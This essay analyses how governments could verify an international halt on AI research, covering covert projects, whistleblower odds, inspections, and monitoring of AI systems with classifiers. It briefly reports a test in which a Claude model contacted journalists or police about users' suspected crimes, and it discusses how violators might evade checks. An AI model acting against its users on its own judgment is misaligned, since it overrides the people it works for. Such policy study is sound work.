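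A small covert group could have seen that the transformer was promising, because an eightfold saving is hard to miss. It would have struggled to discover the error in the data rule. DeepMind confirmed its new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s more than a year. A small group can therefore make some major discoveries, but it may not recognise them or know which of its other ideas will fail in a large model.

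To find out, the group would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect. It could try to use a large, monitored cluster, but under the draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors must check the code before the run begins. A new method in that code would be evidence of banned research. Scher considers such review especially valuable because it could stop covert projects from using the world's largest clusters. But this check does not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, and no review of declared chips can detect work in a secret data centre.

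Some of the evidence that ideas need large tests comes from experiments on very small models. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. Their estimates for 2023 extrapolate the measured trend to training runs thousands of times larger, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap with transformers.

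Even if the pattern is real, it may not hold under an agreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of progress. In both, T is the computation used in training, A is the quality of the algorithms and C is the resulting capability. The usual model is C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. The alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to exploit them. If T is 10 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 1,000 in the usual model, but in the alternative it stays at 100 until T increases.

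If the alternative were correct, limits on training would make many new algorithms useless to a violator. However, the paper also suggests that past innovations may have worked best at large scale because companies were building ever larger models and developed methods to suit them. Researchers restricted to 16 chips would look for methods that work on 16 chips. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because the best-funded laboratories have had little reason to look for them. The need for large tests would probably slow small groups down, but a government would be unwise to rely on it to stop them.

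### How much of the research AI systems do

AI companies now report that their systems do a substantial share of their research. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. Its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the new code in its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

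Research does not speed up in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. Claude wrote about 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but the people checking that code became the bottleneck. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and Claude does 80% of it instantly. The remaining work still takes 60% of the original time, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6). This is consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. In August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, Benzinga reported.

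OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a more independent "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

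OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Both companies measured themselves, and both benefit commercially if people think their systems are powerful. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend, which suggests that the company's motive was not purely commercial.

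Even if these accounts are accurate, people still do an important part of the work. According to eWeek, people at OpenAI decide what needs doing and agents take on limited pieces of it. At Anthropic, people check the code. AI systems seem to be automating engineering faster than the judgement needed to produce sound research.

If so, a covert project in late 2026 could do without many of its engineers but would still need a few experienced people to choose experiments and recognise bad results. They would largely be the people in the core tier of the register. That tier would stay useful longer than the rest of the register, though one of its members could do more damage with fewer colleagues.

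Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A covert project that became this productive would need far fewer people, so fewer insiders could report it. If each insider had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87% with 100 people and about 10% with five.

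### Why officials cannot interview the software

An AI system that does research has no career, salary or change of address to track. Its operator can go from running one copy to a thousand within a day, so counting systems on a register would be of little use.

An inspector could question the system, but its answers would be poor evidence. The inspector might reach a different copy from the one that did the work, and most systems remember earlier sessions only if the operator stores a record of them. The operator also writes the system's instructions and may be able to retrain it. Interviewing human colleagues separately helps because each has their own memories and reasons to talk, but two copies of a system with the same instructions and files would tend to give the same account, whether or not it was true.

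Whistleblower programmes offer protection, money and asylum, which are not incentives for software in the ordinary sense. AI systems have still sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 might email journalists or the police about its users' crimes, as it had in tests that gave it the necessary tools and instructions to take the initiative. But the operator of a covert project would control which messages left the site. If one did get out, investigators would find it hard to tell a real warning from a mistake or a forgery.

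When AI systems do the research, their operator can record every instruction, experiment and result, and inspectors who obtained those records would learn more from them than from any interview. But the operator can also delete the records. Human researchers remember their work even after the files are gone, and they may talk years later, when they have moved abroad or the government has changed.

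### The people a project would still need

Even a highly automated project needs people to decide what it is for, fund it, replace failed chips, repair leaking cooling systems and explain its electricity bill. In its analysis of training spread over many hidden sites, MIRI estimates that this would take tens of thousands of small clusters, with technicians visiting each one, and concludes that the organisers could never be sure that all those technicians would keep quiet.

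This reasoning applies most to projects that need large experiments, because their data centres would employ guards, electricians and maintenance staff. None of these people would be on a register of AI specialists, and many would not know what the machines were doing. The reasoning doesn't apply to a single cluster of 16 chips, which one person could look after. Scher suggests teaching high-risk researchers about the rules and how to report violations. Officials could extend this to data centre technicians and chip dealers, who would only need to know that large undeclared clusters are illegal and where to report one.

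A government would also have its own reasons to keep people involved. Leaders who relied entirely on AI systems would have to trust results that nobody on their side had checked. They would also risk losing control of the systems, which is one of the dangers the agreement is supposed to prevent. These reasons would matter less to leaders who thought they were about to lose a race.

### Monitoring the AI systems

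Officials could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could monitor people. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections. Privacy law protects people, not AI systems, so a government could require a complete record of what a research system does without following researchers or questioning their friends. The system would not need a lawyer or immunity from prosecution, and monitoring would not deter it from lawful work.

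Some privacy problems would remain because people type personal and commercial secrets into AI systems. Scher proposes that automated classifiers read the instructions and answers, and pass a case to a human only when they detect possible banned research. Many AI companies already use classifiers to detect other prohibited uses of their models. He thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers covered every use would be difficult. Users may also disguise what they are asking for.

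Another option is to let declared chips run only approved models. Inspectors would need a list of permitted models, because a list of banned ones would miss dangerous models that nobody had tested. But nobody can yet reliably prove that a model cannot do restricted research. The nearest precedent for enforcing such a list is software meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record.

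All these checks work only on chips the authorities know about, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher concludes that a violator needs both experts and chips until AI systems can do the research themselves, and only chips after that. Interviews with specialists would then reveal little about a fully automated project, and verification would depend mainly on finding hidden hardware.

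The date of the agreement therefore matters a lot. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before anyone built a system that could automate AI research. Their draft would let people keep using whatever models existed when it took effect. They wrote in 2025 that using existing models did not obviously seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer, but that judgement is harder to defend after the developments of 2026. Governments could not recall models that developers had already released for anyone to download.

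Scher suggests limits on training that would make future models poor at AI research. For example, computer code might make up no more than 5% of their training data. This would also make them worse at ordinary programming, one of their most valuable lawful uses.

### Which violators would benefit most

Experiments that need little computing would help small independent groups most, because these groups could run few others. They could start from everything published before the ban, but they would lack the leading companies' secret methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that such secrecy could considerably slow smaller developers' progress towards the frontier. It predicts that they will catch up in the long run as long as the field continues to share some of its advances. A ban on publishing such research would aim to stop that sharing, so an isolated group might make a few discoveries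 and then stall, unless it found an entirely new approach that needed little computing.

A known company would gain less from small experiments, because it already has results from large ones. Automation would be more useful to it, because a few managers could direct AI agents to do banned research without telling most of the staff, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. But the company's chips would be under observation, and inspectors could demand the agents' records. To hide the work, the managers would have to deceive the inspectors or find chips elsewhere.

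Automation would probably help a covert state project most. Such a project can afford a secret data centre large enough to test ideas at scale, but it has trouble finding skilled people who will keep quiet. With AI systems, it would need fewer of them. A state without good models of its own might steal them, and Scher doubts that companies' security would stop a well-resourced government. If AI agents could then do the research, other governments would have to look for the building, the chips and the electricity supply, or hope to hear from one of the few officials and technicians who knew about the project.

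## Weighing the evidence and deciding on an inspection

A government that has followed the register, read intercepted messages, interviewed specialists and listened to whistleblowers will usually have a few weak clues or none. It then has to decide whether the clues justify sending inspectors, and how much an absence of clues should reassure it. It can use probability theory to answer both questions, but most of the numbers in the calculation are guesses.

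### Adding up weak clues

A clue is useful to the extent that it turns up more often at guilty organisations than at innocent ones. Imagine that one in 1,000 companies renting AI chips is doing banned research, so that the odds against any particular company are 999 to 1. Analysts then learn three things about one of them:

- Two people from the core tier of the register have joined it, which happens 10 times as often at guilty companies.
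- It rents more chips than its product seems to need, which is 5 times as common at guilty companies.
- One of its researchers gave an account that conflicts with the computing logs, which is 8 times as common.

On its own, the strongest of these clues would raise the probability of a violation only to 1%. Together, the three clues multiply the odds by 400 (10 × 5 × 8), from 1:999 to 400:999, which is a probability of 29%.

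Analysts may multiply like this only if each clue adds information that the others do not. If the company bought a medical imaging business in the spring, for example, the purchase might explain both the extra chips and the muddled logs. The third clue would then add nothing to the second, the odds would rise by a factor of only 50, and the probability would be 5%. Halving all three guessed ratios has the same effect (5 × 2.5 × 4 = 50). The 29% figure is therefore a reasonable basis for ranking this company above others on a list of suspects, but it would not persuade a foreign government that disputed the guesses.

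### How likely an insider is to reveal a project

Insiders are the likeliest source of strong evidence, so it matters how often they talk. Let p be the chance that one insider reveals the project in a given year, N the number of insiders and t the number of years. If the insiders act independently and p stays constant, the chance that at least one of them reveals the project is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

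The part after the minus sign is the chance that all of them stay silent throughout. Over two years, the model gives these chances of a leak:

| Yearly chance that one insider talks | 10 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 4 in a million | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

The figure of 4 in a million comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would involve too many people to stay secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, and unreliable forensic work at the FBI.

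Grimes's estimate could be too high or too low. All three of his cases are secrets that came out, and leaving out secrets that people are still keeping makes insiders look more likely to talk than they are. But he also deliberately overestimated how many people were involved or how long they kept quiet, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, which lowers the estimate. For PRISM he counted the agency's whole workforce of about 30,000. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, the chance of a leak per informed person was 30 times higher.

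The Soviet biological weapons programme gives a similar figure. Its 30,000 staff produced one detailed revelation in about 15 years, which is one per 450,000 person-years, or about 2 per million person-years. Again, many of the staff knew only a cover story.

In a small covert AI project, most of the researchers would know what they were working on. The agreement would also offer them protection and perhaps money, which few Soviet scientists could expect. Both are reasons to think p would be far higher than Grimes's figure, though careful selection of loyal staff would lower it. With 100 insiders, the chance of a leak within two years in the table ranges from less than 0.1% to 87%, and no one has data to show where in that range an AI project would fall.

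The assumption of independence also tends to make the result too optimistic. A project's managers choose all its staff in the same way, and the same police force watches them all. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff are all talkative, with p at 1%, or all disciplined, with p at 0.1%. The average p is 0.55%, which the formula turns into a 67% chance of a leak from 100 people over two years. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each case, 87% and 18%, and average them, which gives about 52%. Insiders can also influence each other. One colleague's arrest may silence the rest, while news that another has reached safety abroad with her family may encourage several to follow.

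The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that past whistleblower programmes started slowly. Potential whistleblowers have to hear that a programme exists and see that it protects people. So p might be low in the first years of an agreement, when a covert project would have most to gain from the newest methods.

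Finally, officials have to believe the whistleblower. If they recognise and act on only one report in three, the effective p falls to a third. With 100 insiders and a p of 1%, this lowers the chance of discovery within two years from 87% to 49%.

### What finding nothing proves

When every check comes back clean, the state may be complying or the checks may have missed something. Let b be the chance that a state has a covert project before anyone looks, and d the share of such projects that the checks would catch. If the checks find nothing, and never raise false alarms, the chance that a project exists falls to

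b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

| Chance of a project before the checks | After silence, if checks catch 80% | After silence, if checks catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 30% | 8% | 26% |

Finding no evidence of a hidden project is reassuring only when the checks are good. If a government starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that such a project exists, and weak checks find nothing, it should be almost as worried as before, because those checks would probably have missed the project.

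The table also shows why two governments can look at the same clean record and disagree. One that began with a suspicion of 30% will still see a risk of 8% after good checks, while one that began at 1% will see little need for the further inspections its rival wants. Historical evidence can narrow the gap a little. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. That shows how many chips can move illegally, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would break an agreement it had signed itself.

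The same study offers a rare hint about d. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If the median estimate is right, public evidence had revealed somewhat less than half of the total, some of it long after the chips had arrived. Intelligence services presumably know more than journalists, but chips are easier to trace than ideas.

Test exercises like those Wasil and colleagues recommend would measure d better, but a government would need many of them. If investigators succeeded in 8 of 10 exercises, d could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the government initially put the chance of a violation at 10%, finding no evidence would then lower it to between 0.3% and 6%.

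Waiting for further checks may add little evidence, because they may miss the same projects each time. If yearly checks each catch 20% of projects, and a project missed one year is as likely as any other to be caught the next, five years of checks would catch 67%. But the 20% may be the careless projects, which the checks find in the first year, while the rest are hidden too well for the checks ever to find. In that case, finding nothing for five years is no stronger evidence of compliance than finding nothing for one.

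### When methods share a blind spot

Harack and colleagues point out that every verification tool is imperfect, so states often have to combine tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. Combining tools helps more when they fail for different reasons.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence of compliance when detection methods tend to miss the same projects. For example, three methods might each catch half of all covert projects. If they fail independently, a project escapes all three 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and finding nothing lowers a 10% suspicion that a project exists to 1.4%. But if half the projects are large and careless and half are small and careful, each method might catch 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. Each method still catches half of all projects, but 36% now escape all three, and finding nothing lowers the suspicion to almost 4%. Almost all the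 projects that escape are small.

Size probably does create a blind spot of this kind. Whistleblowing and satellite surveillance both get weaker as a project shrinks, for the reasons Koopmanschap and Barten give, even though the two methods seem unrelated. Interviews and employment monitoring both start from the register, so both will miss a specialist if the state leaves that person off it and no other government adds the name. A state that is good at choosing loyal staff will weaken both interviews and whistleblowing.

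Analysts can look for shared blind spots by asking what a project would have to do to escape each method. If one precaution would defeat two methods, they should count the two as little better than one. Money is usually better spent on a method with a different weakness than on a third with the same one, such as reliance on the same list of names.

### Combining personnel checks with hardware checks

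Baker and colleagues built their proposal around this idea. They break verification into four tasks:

1. Confirm that declared AI models and their outputs were produced in the way the developer claims.
2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. Confirm that known data centres are doing no undeclared work.
4. Confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips.

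They then propose six layers of checks. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three depend on equipment. Security features built into AI chips could keep traces of what the chips have done. Devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Sensors outside the chips could measure things such as power use, while a separate, trusted set of chips repeats parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.

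Technical checks and human sources fail for different reasons. Loyal staff may stay silent about a violation, but their silence does not change a power meter's reading. If someone bypasses the meter, a technician may notice. Baker and colleagues call the six layers of verification "largely independent". That seems fair for a chip and a whistleblower, but less so for a whistleblower and an interviewee who work in the same team.

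A report from an insider becomes far more useful when records can confirm it. If an engineer says that colleagues tested a banned method on a declared cluster on 4 March, inspectors can repeat the work recorded for that day. They can then show the result to other governments as evidence without mentioning the engineer. Sensor readings can also guide interviews. If a data centre used more power one night than its declared work required, officials know which staff to question and what to ask.

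Small experiments are hard to detect even with good equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If measurements and declarations agree to within 1%, up to 72,000 chip-hours could still be missing, enough to run 16 chips for six months. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for violations that use thousands of chips for months, where a 1% margin would matter little. People in the building may be more likely than equipment to detect research on a few chips.

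Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the hardware layers until engineers have solved a long list of problems. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely at first on the three personnel layers, which are the most likely to miss the same violations.

### The estimates in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has tried to estimate a covert project's chances of success. On 9 July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what it thinks governments should do, with a supplement on covert projects. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would audit each other's data centres and let AI develop under a ceiling that they raise together.

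*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the supplement. Alexander contributed some of the scenario's text. The post estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and the rest can be traced through sales records. It then assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. Alexander reports that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, estimate that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare, and say that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

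In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research and development, so the project has about 0.5% as much computing power as everyone else uses for research. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests that hiding 500,000 is plausible.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the project would both stay undetected and make progress fast enough to succeed at less than 10% in this scenario. Because this figure combines two chances, it doesn't show how often the checks would catch a project. A figure of 8%, for example, could mean that detection is poor, with an 80% chance of the project staying hidden and a 10% chance of it then being fast enough, or that detection is good, with those two chances reversed. The group has said that by 2040 better technology,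 such as lie detectors, would make it very confident that no covert project existed. It thinks governments would very probably find a project of this size even without that technology, but it is less sure. It also says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that its uncertainty remains substantial.

Readers have raised two objections to the estimate. One questioned why a covert project would need more than ten years for work that the open projects were about a year from finishing, especially since Plan A makes most research public and the cheats could copy it. The authors reply that computing power drives progress and the hidden project would have very little. Another reader argued that China might cheat even if it expected the project to fail, because the agreement would slow the United States in any case. This objection is only partly convincing, since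 China would get the same slowdown by complying and would avoid the penalties for being caught, but it is true that a low chance of success does not by itself deter cheating.

The estimate does not apply to a ban on research. Under Plan A, a covert project has to overtake lawful projects that keep improving with far more chips. Under MIRI's draft agreement, lawful projects stop advancing, possibly for decades, so a covert project that needs more than ten years may have enough time. But it would have no new published discoveries to copy. A project with 500,000 chips also needs buildings, electricity and many staff, so its chance of being detected is a poor guide to that of a team with 16 chips.

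### When suspicion justifies a visit

Governments should require more evidence for responses that could do more harm. An extra interview does little harm, but a visit by foreign inspectors may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, and a military strike may start a war. Suppose overlooking a violation would do 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, and a visit would reliably expose any violation. Inspectors should then visit whenever the chance of a violation exceeds about 2% (1/51). The company with three clues against it, whose chance of violation is 29%, is well above that threshold, but bombing it on the same evidence would be reckless.

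The ratio of 50 is a political choice. Daley describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was technically possible, but opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard this would be to do. He recommends that states agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach, and test their methods against threats that both sides accept as realistic. Otherwise either side can demand more certainty each time they get close to an agreement.

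### From a question to an inspection

The draft agreement sets out how a suspicion can lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The rules are in Articles X and XI:

1. A party tells the suspected state about its concern, and informs the Executive Council and the head of the Technical Body. The suspected state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
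2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council can ask the Technical Body to collect more documents or hold closed technical meetings. A party can also request an inspection.
3. The Council considers whether there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. It may ask for more, drop the matter or approve a visit, which requires consensus.
4. The state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.

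Both the state under inspection and the state that asked for the visit must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Each party's territory can receive at most 20 visits a year, unless the Council changes the limit by consensus.

A state that goes through every step may have to wait up to six days, plus the time the Council takes to decide, for which Article X sets no deadline. Scher and colleagues chose five days for the explanation because digital work moves quickly, and suggest that even this may be too long. Asking for an explanation also warns the suspect, whose staff can delete files in minutes. Searching cars at the gate will not recover a method that an engineer has memorised. Article X lets parties request an inspection directly, so a government with good intelligence would probably skip the first step.

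The value of 20 inspections a year depends almost entirely on the intelligence, interviews and tips used to choose the sites, because there are so many places where someone could keep 16 chips. If a country had 10,000 plausible buildings, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have a 0.2% chance of visiting the right one. If they instead followed the 20 best leads, each with a 29% chance of being right, they would reach five or six real violations on average.

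### The power to block a visit

The requirement for consensus is the most serious weakness in this procedure, because Article X does not exclude a suspected state from the Council's decision. China could block a visit to a Chinese laboratory and the United States could block one to an American company, so inspections would be possible mainly in countries without a seat on the Council.

Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, but the Convention puts the burden the other way round:

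| | Draft agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The Council must approve the visit by consensus | The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it |
| Role of the suspected state | It can block the visit if it sits on the Council | Neither the suspected state nor the accuser votes |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
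| Yearly limit | 20 visits on each party's territory | None |

Even with this stronger right, no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Convention. A government that requests one and finds nothing looks foolish, reveals what it believed and invites a request in return. States have also had gentler options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the Convention's inspectors to come to Britain to identify the poison. It did not demand a visit to a Russian site.

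An unused right may still deter, since a violator cannot know that nobody will ever use it. But the Convention's rules for protecting secrets would be awkward to copy for AI, because they let the host cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems during a visit. Inspectors can still take samples at a chemical plant, but they would have little to examine at an AI laboratory whose computers were logged off.

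Excluding the suspected state from the vote would not work while the Council has two members, because the accuser would then decide alone. The drafters could add more members, or give the United States and China a small number of visits each year that nobody can block. The second option would probably be easier to negotiate. The small number of visits would limit harassment, and the two governments would be bargaining over a number, much as Washington and Moscow did in 1963.

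Without such a change, the draft makes peaceful checks harder to authorise than force. An inspection needs the Council's consensus, but a state may take "Protective Actions" as a last resort without prior approval, subject to the Council's later review. A government that cannot get inspectors into a building might then feel pushed towards attacking it.

### Reading a refusal and a clean inspection

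A blocked visit is itself some evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a party which refuses to cooperate has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Under the draft, though, a Council member has the right to vote against a visit. Innocent states may also refuse to protect military secrets. If violators refuse 90% of the time and innocent states 30%, a refusal triples the odds of a violation, raising a probability of 29% to 55%. That could be enough to justify sanctions or a demand for interviews, but an air strike would require much stronger evidence.

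A visit that finds nothing should lower suspicion, but how much depends on what the inspectors could see. If they would recognise banned research 60% of the time when it was there, a clean visit would cut the 29% to about 14%. The site would still be far more suspicious than an average company, and the better next step might be to interview the people who left in the week before the inspectors arrived.
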